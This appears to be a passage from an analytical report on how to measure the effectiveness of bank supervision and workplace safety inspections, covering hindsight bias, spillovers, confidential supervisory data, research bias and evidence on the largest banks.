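Counting failures over a long period would average out luck, but researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each failure. After the 2007–09 crisis, the Federal Reserve shifted supervisory hours from small banks to large ones. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this reduced risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, so average risk across all banks rose. Supervisors did worse if every failure counts equally, but they may have done better if one large failure does as much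 harm as fifty small ones. Eisenbach and colleagues accept that choosing between these conclusions also requires a judgment about what society should value.

Even a worthwhile improvement may be too small to detect. One estimate is that bank distress would have been about 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with its 2014 level of staff. Detecting a 10% fall in severe stress from its average of 5.3% would take about 27,000 bank-years in each group.

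Reviews of failed banks avoid this problem by examining decisions instead of counting results, but the reviewers already know that the bank failed. Bowman has said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" of SVB's risks a year before it collapsed, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026). In October she said at least nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Once the bank has failed, it is easy to exaggerate what supervisors should have known, although what they did know is a matter of record.

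The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* argues that some distance from the events allows a more objective evaluation. That may be true of the politics, but distance does not remove hindsight bias. McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, reports that Starling's interim findings rest on interviews with 16 San Francisco Fed employees, all of whom knew which warnings had turned out to matter.

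Reviews of failed banks lack a comparison with banks that had similar warnings and survived. Since 1991 the law has required inspectors general to investigate every failure that causes a material loss to the insurance fund, but Tarullo describes no equivalent duty to investigate survivors. Suppose 40 banks have the same serious warning and two of them fail. Reviewers of the failures will find the warning in both files and may conclude that supervisors ignored an obvious danger, although 95% of the banks with that warning survived.

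An agency could test for hindsight bias by giving outside reviewers the files of failed and surviving banks up to the same date, with names and later events removed, and asking them where supervisors should have stepped in. If the reviewers chose survivors as often as failures, the warnings were not as clear as they later seemed. Most failed banks are small and obscure enough for this test, but reviewers would recognize SVB even without its name.

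## Does inspecting one firm change the behavior of others?

Comparing closely supervised banks with other banks also assumes that overseeing one bank does not change what happens at the rest. Writing a bank's outcomes as Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) makes this assumption, because it gives the bank one outcome with close supervision and one without, whatever supervisors do elsewhere. Statisticians call the assumption "no interference", and an effect that violates it is a spillover. Even in a randomized study, spillovers can make oversight look better or worse than it is, depending on whether they harm or help the comparison firms.

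### Examiners taken from other banks

An agency with a fixed staff can watch one bank more closely only by watching others less. Suppose it moves an examiner from bank B to bank A, and that 3% of loans would otherwise have gone bad at each. The share falls to 2.5% at A and rises to 3.5% at B. A researcher who uses B to estimate what would have happened at A without the move will find a benefit of one percentage point, twice the true effect on A. The average share across the two banks is still 3%.

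The Federal Reserve made a trade-off of this kind when it shifted supervisory hours toward large companies after 2008. Its staff grew, but it also had to supervise new companies such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Eisenbach and colleagues report that, for a given size and rating, hours fell by roughly 20% at small companies and rose by roughly 90% at large ones (those with at least $10 billion in assets). The 90% seems to be the rise relative to small companies. Their regression implies that hours at large companies rose by a little under half, and the decline at small companies accounts for the rest of the gap.

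They then used their model to calculate what would have happened if the Fed had kept its old priorities with the same total hours. The change in priorities lowered the yearly probability of severe stress by 0.12 percentage points at large companies and raised it by 1.1 points at small ones. Average risk rose by 0.9 points if every company counts equally, but hardly changed if companies are weighted by assets.

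The difference in hours helps explain the imbalance. A large company received about 6,900 hours a year on average and a small one about 310, so 1% of the large company's hours equals 22% of the small company's. The model assumes that effects depend on the percentage change in hours, so moving an hour from a small company to a large one does much more harm than good to the average. If that assumption is wrong, the trade-off could be milder.

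A fixed number of supervisory staff may also affect the results of the study of district rank, which matched each district's largest companies with lower-ranked companies elsewhere. Those lower-ranked companies had probably lost hours to the leaders of their own districts. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that extra attention to district leaders raised the probability of severe stress at companies with less than $10 billion in assets by about 0.7 percentage points. Part of the gap between the leaders and their matches could therefore come from harm to the matches. Researchers who have records of hours at every bank can allow for this, but few do.

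### Firms that behave because of what happened next door

Inspections can also help firms that no inspector visits. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* describes penalties as an incentive for other employers as well as for the one that pays. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measures such a spillover using a rule about press releases.

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector, comparing those near a workplace fined just above the cutoff with those near one fined just below it. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could hardly have arranged to stay under it.

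The offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. In the working-paper version, Johnson (2017) found that inspectors recorded 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at neighbors within 5 km when the fine was above the cutoff. The estimated effect of a press release is therefore

0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations,

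a fall of 73% from an average of about 2.4.

Several checks support this result. Workplaces in other sectors did not change, and made-up cutoffs showed no effect. Before 2009, when only two regions used the $40,000 cutoff, it affected neighbors only in those regions. The result also held for inspections OSHA had planned in advance, so it does not depend on press releases changing who complained to OSHA.

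The evidence on accidents is weaker. Over three years, the neighbors of a workplace fined above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalization of at least three workers. The comparison group averaged about 0.28. Dividing 0.13 by 0.26 would mean that each press release prevented 0.5 of these inspections. A decrease is plausible, but one larger than the comparison group's average is hard to believe.

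In the published article, Johnson equates one press release with 210 extra inspections. His working paper gave a figure of 40 or more, which left out workplaces more than 5 km away. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, so the equivalent number of inspections depends heavily on how many neighboring workplaces are counted.

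Johnson's results show that spillovers can be large, but not that inspections alone cause them. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff were inspected and received similar fines, so comparing them isolates the effect of publicity. Neighbors improved only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction more than they feared another inspection. According to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

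Fines may also deter other firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005), whom Johnson cites, found that environmental inspections ending in a fine reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. This effect is probably weaker in banking, where confidentiality may prevent a bank from learning what happened to other banks.

When inspections also deter uninspected firms, comparing the two groups makes inspections look less effective than they are. Careful matching can make this worse. In the California study of workplace safety, for example, the controls were in the same industry and region as the inspected workplaces, so they were especially likely to hear about the inspections.

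### Preparing for a visit

A bank can also respond to an examination before it happens. Correia and colleagues note that supervisors announce examinations well in advance. In the two months before examiners arrive, banks become slightly more likely to correct accounts they have already filed. A researcher who uses those two months as the baseline will underestimate the examination's effect, because the baseline already includes part of it. For corrections to accounts, the error is small, and an earlier baseline would mostly avoid it.

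Anticipation matters more when a bank can change its risk quickly. On October 23, 2013, the European Central Bank announced that it would review the assets that 130 large banks held on December 31. *Stressed Banks* used German records to compare banks under review with other banks. After the announcement, the reviewed banks cut their holdings of the riskiest securities by 26% relative to the other banks. They cut the riskiest loans, which are harder to sell, by only 3%. Nothing similar happened at the end of 2012 or 2014, so the cuts were not a routine year-end adjustment.

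Because the banks bought risky securities again once the review ended in July 2014, the estimated effect can depend on which dates are compared. Comparing September with December 2013 makes the review look very effective at reducing risky securities, while comparing December with late 2014 makes it look as if the review encouraged banks to buy them. Comparing September with late 2014 would come closest to the lasting effect on securities, which was small.

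### Monitoring and risk that move elsewhere

When supervisors withdraw, others may take over part of their work. Bisetti studied a 2006 change in which the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for detailed reporting by holding companies from $150 million to $500 million. Affected companies with listed shares then increased their spending on internal controls by 25%. But companies just below the new cutoff set aside less money against bad loans than expected given their circumstances, so private monitoring apparently did not fully replace the Fed's.

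The size cutoff for less frequent examinations moved to $500 million at about the same time, so some companies may have been replacing examiners' visits as well as the Fed's use of their reports. Bisetti concludes, however, that other policy changes do not explain the fall in the companies' market value.

Comparing the affected companies with slightly larger ones measures the effect of the cut in supervision after the affected companies had paid for replacement monitoring. This estimate is the right one for an agency considering the same cut, but it understates how much monitoring the supervisors had been doing. It may also poorly predict the effect of a much larger cut, because a few companies can hire more auditors more easily than a whole industry can.

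Inspection can also shift risk to firms that are not inspected. During the European review, investment funds outside its scope bought the risky securities that the reviewed banks were selling, according to *Stressed Banks*. The most active buyers were funds that already held securities issued by those banks. If such a fund got into trouble and had to sell its bank-issued securities, some of the risk could return to the banks.

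A study that covers only banks will therefore overstate how much risk the review removed from the financial system. The error is larger if the risk moves to the comparison banks, because the study then counts it twice.

### The value of having a supervisor

Suppose a region has 1,000 workplaces, each with a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year, so about 100 accidents are expected. An agency starts to inspect 100 workplaces a year, chosen by a secret lottery. Every employer takes the same extra care because an inspector might come, and the chance of an accident falls to 5% everywhere. The inspected workplaces then have about 5 accidents and the other 900 have about 45, which is a rate of 5% in both groups. Comparing the groups gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the lottery was run perfectly and the program prevents half of all accidents.

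To see what the lottery misses, write Y(1, s) for the accident rate among inspected workplaces when the agency inspects a share s of them all, and Y(0, s) for the rate among the rest. The effect of the whole program on the average accident rate is

[Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)] + s × [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)].

The lottery estimates only the second bracket, which is zero here. The first bracket, deterrence, equals −5 percentage points. Data from inside the region cannot reveal it, because every workplace there faces the threat of inspection.

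Most studies of bank supervision measure only the effect of slightly more or less oversight, not the value of having a supervisor.

The difference matters when people use these studies to judge budgets. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in supervisory hours would save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The extra hours would cost $16 million at the Fed, or $47 million if the other federal bank supervisors expanded as well. They present this as a rough calculation, and the estimated saving is probably too high even for a small increase. The calculation applies the average company's fall in failure risk, 0.012 percentage points, to the assets of all companies, but most assets belong to large companies, which rarely fail. Weighted by assets, the yearly chance of failure in their data is only 0.08%, so 1% more hours would have to remove 15% of that risk to produce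 the estimated saving.

If the extra hours instead reduced every company's risk by the same proportion, the saving would be about $41 million, roughly equal to the cost. This excludes any harm that a failure does to other firms. Neither figure is an estimate of what a country would lose by dismissing all its examiners.

To estimate the total effect, researchers need places where the whole system differs. An agency could randomly assign regions to have different shares of their workplaces inspected, then choose the workplaces within each region by lottery. Continuing the example, the results might look like this:

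| Share inspected | Accident rate, inspected | Accident rate, not inspected | Accidents per 1,000 workplaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 40 |

Comparing workplaces in the same region still shows no effect. Comparing regions shows that the first 100 inspections prevent 50 accidents and the next 100 prevent 10. A legislature needs the first estimate to decide whether to abolish a program of 100 inspections and the second to decide whether to double it.

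The regions would have to be large, because spillovers like those from OSHA's press releases can reach workplaces 50 km away. The extra inspectors would also have to be new staff, because borrowing them from the comparison regions would reduce inspections there. A workplace safety agency might find enough separate cities to do this, but bank supervisors would struggle because they have so few regions to randomize.

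The relocation to Dallas in 1983 is the nearest equivalent in banking, but it may understate the value of having a supervisor, since the thrifts could expect supervisors to return and so some may have taken less risk. Displacement could instead lead it to overstate that value, if the thrifts merely took over risky loans that commercial banks would otherwise have made. There is little sign of this, since commercial banks in the district did not reduce their share of risky lending relative to similar banks elsewhere.

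## Who can study supervisors when the data are confidential?

Most of the strongest studies of bank supervision use records that are confidential by law. As a result, many of the people who can test whether supervision is effective work for the supervisory agencies.

### What US law keeps secret

Outsiders can see a good deal about a US bank. Banks publish their accounts every quarter, failures are public, and agencies must publish their final enforcement orders. The FDIC also publishes the number of banks it considers troubled, but not their names.

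Much less is public about what supervisors do before they issue a formal order. Ratings, examination reports, private demands for correction and agencies' internal memos are confidential supervisory information, and records of staff hours are not public either. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts material related to bank examinations. A bank generally needs its supervisor's permission to publish its own rating. The OCC (2026) notes in a proposed rule that its current regulations suggest unauthorized disclosure could be a crime. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have broadly similar rules, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026). An examination report stays confidential even after the bank closes.

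Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) write in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that US supervisors have used their discretion "mostly in secret" for more than 160 years.

The OCC gives two main reasons for keeping supervisory data confidential. News of a bad rating could drive away a bank's customers and start a run. Banks would also be less open with examiners, and examiners less willing to criticize, if either expected the public to read what they said. These are good reasons not to publish a bank's current rating, but weaker reasons to deny researchers access, because a study rarely needs to name a bank and can often use old records.

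### Proposals to loosen the rules

The FDIC proposed changes to its rules on disclosing confidential supervisory information in June 2026, and the OCC did the same in August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) says these would be the biggest updates to the rules in decades. Most of the changes would help banks share information with affiliates, contractors and possible merger partners. Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, after the FDIC extended its deadline. In August, Simpson Thacher described a similar Federal Reserve proposal as only a possibility.

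Researchers would gain most from the provisions on old records. The OCC would generally release records at least 25 years old on request, unless it had good cause to withhold them, and it mentions academics among those who would benefit. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) proposes to let banks themselves disclose information of that age. Researchers could then study the early years of the rotation between state and federal examiners. They might also get examination reports on the thrifts in the Dallas study, because the OCC's proposal treats the board that employed those examiners as a predecessor agency. But records from the 2008 crisis would not start to open until 2033, and those from Silicon Valley Bank's last months would stay closed until 2048.

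The OCC would also let banks share confidential information with nonprofit organizations, including universities, that publish anonymized totals. This would give outsiders recent data, but only from banks that chose to take part. Suppose 20 of 100 banks think their last examination was unfair. If half of those 20 share their reports and only 10% of the others do, 10 of the 18 reports will come from banks that think their examination was unfair. A researcher would see complaints at 56% of the participating banks, when the true figure for all 100 is 20%.

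The proposal would also make such studies hard to check. According to Simpson Thacher, each collection of data could last no more than three months. The OCC would require the university to destroy or return the information once it had served its purpose, so nobody could rerun the analysis later.

In another recent change, the agencies said in July 2026 that they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). This protects banks from hackers, but it may leave future researchers with less to study because the agencies cannot release documents they did not keep.

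### Who has done the research

The table lists the main studies of individual banks, with the authors' employers at around the time they did the work.

| Study | Data | Authors' employers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenbach and colleagues, supervisory hours | Internal staff hours and ratings | New York Fed, MIT |
| Hirtle and colleagues, district rank | Internal staff hours | New York Fed |
| Agarwal and colleagues, state and federal rotation | Confidential ratings | New York Fed, universities |
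| Rezende and Wu, examination frequency | Confidential examination records | Federal Reserve Board |
| Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, individual examiners | Confidential ratings, linked to examiners | Federal Reserve Board, universities |
| Correia and colleagues, failing banks | Confidential examination records | Federal Reserve, MIT |
| Passalacqua and colleagues, Italian inspections | Internal inspection records | Bank of Italy, Harvard |
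| Bonfim and colleagues, Portuguese inspections | Internal inspection and loan records | Bank of Portugal, universities |
| Kandrac and Schlusche, the move to Dallas | Thrifts' accounts and historical documents | Federal Reserve Board |
| Granja and Leuz, the end of the OTS | Mostly public data on banks and lending | University of Chicago |
| Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, office closures | Office locations and public accounts | Universities |
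| Bisetti, reduced surveillance | Public filings and share prices | University |

The first eight studies use confidential records, and each has at least one author at an institution whose records or staff it examines. University economists co-wrote most of them. Kandrac and Schlusche also worked for a supervisory agency, but they studied a different one, which no longer exists.

An advantage of this arrangement is that an economist at the New York Fed can ask an examiner what a code in the time sheets means, while an outsider might misread it. Hirtle and Kovner, who both worked there, suggest that secrecy may be partly why economists have paid so little attention to supervision.

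Because the data are confidential, hardly anyone can check the results. Correia and colleagues may have overstated the cut in dividends by adding up running totals, but an outsider cannot rerun the comparison to find out. Bank dividends are public, but the list of which banks had which examiners is not. For the same reason, outsiders cannot test whether a result depends on one unusual district or one choice of control variables.

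Public enforcement actions are a poor substitute for confidential data because they show only problems that supervisors could not, or did not, settle privately. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 private demands a year. Banks satisfy 950, and the other 50 lead to public orders. If the agency becomes more persuasive and banks satisfy 980, only 20 public orders will follow. Anyone who measures supervision by counting public orders will conclude that it has become 60% weaker.

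Agencies may also decide which studies the public sees. Suppose extra examinations reduce the share of bad loans by one percentage point, and every study of them has a standard error of one point. If managers release only studies that find a statistically significant reduction, the released estimates will average about 2.5 points, even if every study is honest and competent. Academic journals can cause the same distortion by preferring significant results, so moving the research to universities would not remove it.

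### Do central bankers rate their own policies too highly?

The closest evidence on whether researchers' employers affect their findings concerns monetary policy, not bank supervision. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to support the economy, and compared those by central bank economists with those by academics.

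All of the central bankers' papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academics' papers did. The central bankers also found larger effects on output and inflation and used more positive language in their abstracts. The gap was similar among published papers, so differences in quality probably do not explain it.

Fabo and colleagues also followed the central bankers' careers. Those who estimated an effect on output one standard deviation larger rose about half a rank further, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. Researchers at the German central bank, whose leaders opposed quantitative easing, found smaller effects than academics did, although that evidence is statistically weak.

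They then surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks. Managers always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did so at another 21%. At a third of the banks, the board at least sometimes had to approve a paper. Managers sometimes assigned topics directly at half the banks and often did so at another 21%.

None of this proves that anyone slanted a result. Economists who believe in government intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, and they may then trust evidence that agrees with them. Fabo and colleagues say this explanation is possible but that they have no direct evidence for or against it.

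Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, argue that a few extreme estimates produce much of the gap. An ordinary regression gives extreme estimates a lot of influence because it squares each error. Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with two methods that are less sensitive to them. The table shows how much higher central bankers put the peak effect of bond purchases worth 1% of GDP, before adding controls.

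| Method | Extra effect on output (points) | p-value | Extra effect on prices (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Median regression | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Regression that gives outliers little weight | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The gaps in the first row are large relative to the average peak effect across all 54 studies, which was 0.24% for output and 0.19% for prices. Most of the gap in output disappears with the other methods. Weale and Wieladek say that none of their alternative estimates is significant, but one of them, for inflation, has a p-value of 0.03. They confirm the findings about careers and positive language.

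In a reply later published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, Fabo and colleagues examined the extreme estimates and found no reason to give them less weight. Most came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals.

Both sides could be right if a typical central bank paper reports about the same effect as a typical academic one, but most of the very large estimates come from central banks. Policymakers who rely on the best-known papers would then get too favorable an impression if the very large estimates are wrong.

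Neither side is neutral. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the 54 papers while working at the Bank of England. On the other side, the 2020 version by Fabo and colleagues lists central bank affiliations for three of its four authors, which at least shows that central banks sometimes release research that embarrasses them.

### Whether this applies to supervision

Nobody seems to have run the same test on studies of bank supervision. It would be difficult because, while the studies of quantitative easing mostly tried to measure the same thing, insiders who study supervision have data on staff hours and ratings, and outsiders have office locations and public accounts. If their results differed, the reason could be the data rather than the employer. University economists are also an imperfect comparison group when they need an agency's permission to see its records. Fabo and colleagues mention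 that academics may slant their work to gain access to private data.

It is not obvious which results an agency's managers would prefer. They might like evidence that examinations prevent failures, but the Federal Reserve's current leaders are cutting supervisory staff and might prefer evidence that many examinations achieve little. If there is pressure, its direction could therefore change with the leadership, as the German exception suggests.

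Economists who work for supervisors have published many unflattering results. Rezende, at the Federal Reserve Board, found that agencies seem to attract banks by rating newcomers leniently. Other studies with Federal Reserve authors found that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, that ratings change after trouble appears instead of predicting it, and that the Fed's shift of staff toward large companies raised average risk. The rotation study is a weaker example because the examiners it found lenient worked for the states, not the Fed.

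These papers are strong evidence that managers do not block all criticism, but weaker evidence that the main estimates are unbiased. An agency can use a finding that examiners are slow or inconsistent to support a request for more staff and better training. An agency's own study concluding that its extra examinations did not reduce risk would be more convincing. None of the eight confidential studies in the table reaches that conclusion, which could be because examinations work or because agencies do not release such studies.

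Outsiders using public data mostly agree with authors who work for the agencies, which is the best reason to think that authors' employers do not explain the overall pattern. Granja and Leuz, Bisetti, and Gopalan and colleagues all found some benefit from closer oversight without needing an agency's approval. Because each studied a different change, their agreement is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

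### What outsiders have used instead

Outsiders have found several ways to observe supervisors indirectly. Historians, for example, can read old examination reports and correspondence in public archives, which show what examiners thought. But many of these records describe banks without deposit insurance or modern capital rules, so findings from them may not apply today.

Supervisory fees are more recent and easier to obtain. They can reveal an agency's incentives, such as how much it would lose if a large bank left. But fees depend heavily on a bank's size, so they are a poor measure of how many hours examiners spent there or how strict they were.

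Researchers can use office locations to work out how far examiners have to travel. If an office closes, they can identify the affected banks without seeing any ratings. But they cannot tell whether examiners now visit less often, stay for less time or know less about the local economy, and each of those problems would need a different solution.

Revisions to public accounts come closer to showing what examiners did, because banks revise their figures much more often around examinations. But banks also make revisions to correct mistakes they find themselves, and many supervisory demands, such as an order to plan better for a sudden loss of deposits, never affect past accounts.

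Inspectors general publish reviews of failed banks. These reviews often include the past ratings and examination dates that outsiders most want, but they cover only banks that failed.

### Opening the data without naming banks

A secure data room would help most with recent records. Germany's central bank lets approved outside researchers analyze anonymized data on banks' loans and securities at a supervised workplace in Frankfurt. The Bank of Portugal's research laboratory can give outsiders altered data to write their code with, then run the code on the real data. US agencies could offer something similar for ratings and staff hours, although anyone could recognize the very largest banks by their size, even with names removed.

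The main obstacle in the United States may be regulators' unwillingness to disclose confidential records, more than the law. The OCC's proposal would let it disclose them whenever it considered this necessary or appropriate, and the FDIC's would let it do so for "good cause". The FDIC does not list research among the factors it would consider in determining good cause, but the list is not exhaustive.

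The agency still decides who can use a data room. It could favor friendly researchers or delay a paper by taking months to check it for confidential details. One safeguard would be a rule that the agency can refuse a project or a result only to protect confidentiality, and must do so within a fixed time. Publishing a list of all approved projects, including abandoned ones, would also show how many studies never led to a paper.

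Delayed release requires less trust, because anyone could use the records. But under the 25-year rule, results would arrive too late to guide most decisions about supervision. A ten-year delay would already have opened the records of the 2008 crisis. The OCC asked for comments on whether 25 years is the right period and whether to anonymize the data. Anonymized records could probably be released sooner, although a bank's size, location and accounts might still identify it.

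Independent replication can begin without making the data public. In France, an agency called cascad reruns researchers' code on confidential data and certifies whether it reproduces their results. This would catch mistakes in calculation but not a bad comparison group. To find that, a second team needs freedom to change the method. Economists at the FDIC could do this for a Federal Reserve study, since the agencies already share many examination records. A team from outside government would be more independent.

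Researchers can also register an analysis plan, which commits them to an outcome, comparison group and method before they see the results. The 4% estimate in the federal study of workplace inspections came from a registered plan. A plan is less convincing when researchers already know the data, as economists at a supervisory agency often do. It would work better for a study of the Federal Reserve's planned new regions, because nobody has yet seen how banks will perform under them. Researchers could register now which companies they will compare and for how long, and promise to publish whatever they find.

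## Do findings from smaller banks hold for the largest ones?

Governments have the most to fear from the failure of their largest banks, but most of the evidence on supervision comes from much smaller ones. The table shows which banks the main studies cover and what limits each study's usefulness for understanding the largest banks.

| Study | Banks it covers | Limit at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
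| State and federal rotation, including Correia and colleagues | State-chartered banks with good ratings and less than $10 billion in assets | State and federal examiners visit larger banks together |
| Size threshold for examination frequency | Mainly banks near $250 million or $500 million in assets | Larger banks all need an examination every year |
| Rotation of lead examiners | Banks that share a pool of lead examiners within a state | The largest banks have dedicated teams |
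| Hirtle and colleagues, district rank | Holding companies with up to about $100 billion | No lower-ranked company resembles the very largest |
| Eisenbach and colleagues, supervisory hours | About 770 holding companies with at least $1 billion | The largest are included but supply few observations |
| Kandrac and Schlusche, the move to Dallas | Federally chartered thrifts in the 1980s | These were specialist lenders under a system that no longer exists |
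| Surprise inspections in Italy | Small mutual banks | The largest banks know their inspection dates in advance |
| Special inspections in Portugal | The country's eight largest banking groups | No uninspected bank was of similar size |

The Dallas case differs from modern supervision of large banks in more than bank size. Kandrac and Schlusche describe a system in which thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them, and supervisors and examiners communicated poorly. Mortgages made up about 80% of the thrift industry's assets in 1980, so a thrift that lost its supervisors could take more risk simply by lending to property developers. A global bank has many more ways to take risk, but it also has several supervisors and many investors watching it. Losing one team of supervisors could therefore do either more harm or less harm than it did in Dallas.

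### Why the largest banks have no comparison group

Matching works only where a researcher can find both treated and untreated firms with the same characteristics. This range is called the common support. If D = 1 for treated firms and X stands for a firm's characteristics, the condition is

0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1.

If every firm with characteristics x gets the treatment, the probability of treatment given x is 1, and nobody can observe how such a firm would do without it.

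In the study of district rank, the treatment is the extra attention that the largest companies in each Federal Reserve district receive. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets. It would have ranked far lower in the New York district, where the sixth- to tenth-largest companies averaged $291 billion. The largest company in New York had $2.6 trillion and would have ranked among the largest in any district.

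No lower-ranked company was close enough in size to be a match for New York's largest company. Hirtle and colleagues count a company as top-ranked if it is among the five largest in its district or within 25% of the fifth-largest company's size. New York's fifth-largest company had $516 billion, more than the fifth-largest in any other district, so a lower-ranked company in any district had to have less than about $387 billion. New York's largest company was more than six times that size.

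In practice the limit was much lower, and the largest top-ranked company with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. This is probably because the study also matches on several other characteristics and leaves out foreign-owned companies and specialists such as credit card banks. Only 2,959 of the 4,835 quarterly observations on top-ranked companies had suitable matches. The published averages imply geometric means of about $9 billion in assets and 23 legal entities for matched companies, compared with about $50 billion and 115 for unmatched ones.

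The Federal Reserve's planned supervisory regions will not solve this problem, because a company with $2.6 trillion in assets would rank near the top of any region. District rank may also matter less for the largest companies, because a central committee has coordinated their supervision across Reserve Banks since 2012.

### What happens when a regression includes them anyway

A regression can produce an estimate for companies outside the common support only by assuming that the pattern among smaller companies continues. When Hirtle and colleagues used district rank as an instrument for hours, they left out companies larger than any lower-ranked one. They report similar findings with those companies included, but this is weak evidence about the largest companies because they make up only about 1% of the observations.

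An instrument estimates a local effect, which is a weighted average across the firms whose oversight it changes:

estimate = (weight of smaller banks × their effect) + (weight of largest banks × their effect).

Suppose the largest banks have a weight of 2% in the estimate, and closer supervision lowers the risk of serious trouble by 2 percentage points at smaller banks. The estimate will be −2 points if supervision has the same effect at the largest banks and −1.96 points if it has no effect there, a difference too small for any realistic study to detect.

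Eisenbach and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they left out companies with more than $50 billion in assets, about 7.5% of their observations. This suggests that the estimates hold for the smaller companies and are not driven by a few very large ones. But it also means that the overall estimate would probably be about the same whatever effect supervision had on the largest companies.

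Even among companies with less than $100 billion in assets, some results depend on the New York district, which has the biggest companies and supplies many of the lower-ranked matches for top-ranked companies in other districts. With controls for district conditions, Hirtle and colleagues estimate that top-ranked companies' share of bad loans is 0.22 percentage points lower than their matches'. Without New York's companies, the difference falls to 0.10 points, with a p-value of 0.43. The estimated reduction in earnings volatility shrinks by only about 15%, so it is the safer finding to rely on.

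### Why the effect may differ at the top

More supervision takes a different form at a very large bank. Examiners may not visit a small, healthy holding company every year, so an extra examination can be most of the attention the company gets. A very large bank has a resident team every year, and extra hours mean adding people to it. The twentieth examiner may find less than the first, but a large team can include specialists in derivatives or computer systems whom a small bank would never see.

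Complexity could also make supervision less effective. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors may lack the resources to work effectively at large and complex companies, even when they devote extra attention to them. Extra hours will do little if no one on the team understands the debts among a company's hundred legal entities.

Supervisors may also tolerate problems at large banks because these banks have more influence. When Chase and its successor changed charters, they cut an agency's revenue more sharply than any small bank could.

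The expectation of a government rescue could make supervision either more or less effective at the largest banks than at small ones. Creditors who expect the government to save a bank charge it less for taking risks, so its owners have more reason to take them. An extra hour of supervision might then achieve more than at a small bank, because there is more risk to prevent. But in Repullo's model the supervisor restrains risk by threatening to close the bank, and that threat is much weaker if everyone believes closure would cause a crisis.

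### The case for applying the results to larger banks

The best evidence that the effect does not shrink as companies get larger comes from the three instruments that Eisenbach and colleagues used. Examination timing mainly changes hours at healthy, simple companies with less than $10 billion in assets. District rank mostly affects larger companies, since 82% of the top-ranked companies have more than $10 billion. Workload at other companies in the district affects companies of every size. Estimates from all three suggest that extra hours reduce severe stress.

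The estimated effect is, if anything, larger at large companies. Estimates based on examination timing suggest that doubling a company's supervisory hours lowers its chance of very low profits by 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The reduction is 6.9 points when the estimate is based on district rank, which is significant. District rank also gives the largest estimate for severe stress, but market power at leading local banks may explain part of both district-rank results.

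Eisenbach and colleagues also find economies of scale in supervision. In their model, the hours needed to keep a bank's risk at a given level are

H = c × Aᵅ,

where A is the bank's assets and c depends on how risky the bank is and how safe supervisors want it to be. If α (alpha) is below 1, a bank twice as large needs less than twice the hours. Their estimates of α are 0.52 for severe stress, 0.60 for failure and 0.76 for low profits, although the last is not significantly below 1.

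With α at 0.60, splitting a bank in half would raise the total supervisory hours needed by about 32%, because 2 × 0.5⁰·⁶ ≈ 1.32. Eisenbach and colleagues conclude that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless supervisors got more resources. They see no sign that banks have become too big to supervise.

### How far that case goes

Failing to find a difference between the instruments is weak evidence that the effects are equal. In the units of the model's distress score, the estimated effect of hours on severe stress is 0.442 with district rank and 0.307 with examination timing. Their standard errors are 0.184 and 0.067. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference is 0.135, with a standard error of

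√(0.184² + 0.067²) ≈ 0.196.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the effects at large and small companies runs from −0.25 to 0.52. If the effect at small companies is 0.307, the effect at large ones could be less than a fifth of that or more than two and a half times as large. Even if extra hours had no effect at large companies, this comparison would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

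The district-rank estimate is significantly different from zero on its own, which is better evidence that hours matter at companies with more than $10 billion in assets. But such a company could still be a hundredth the size of the largest.

The evidence on failure is weaker. Only one top-ranked company in the sample failed, so Eisenbach and colleagues did not use district rank to study failures. The estimate based on workload alone is a small reduction in failures that is not statistically significant. The strong result comes from examination timing, so the finding that extra hours prevent failures rests mainly on companies with less than $10 billion in assets.

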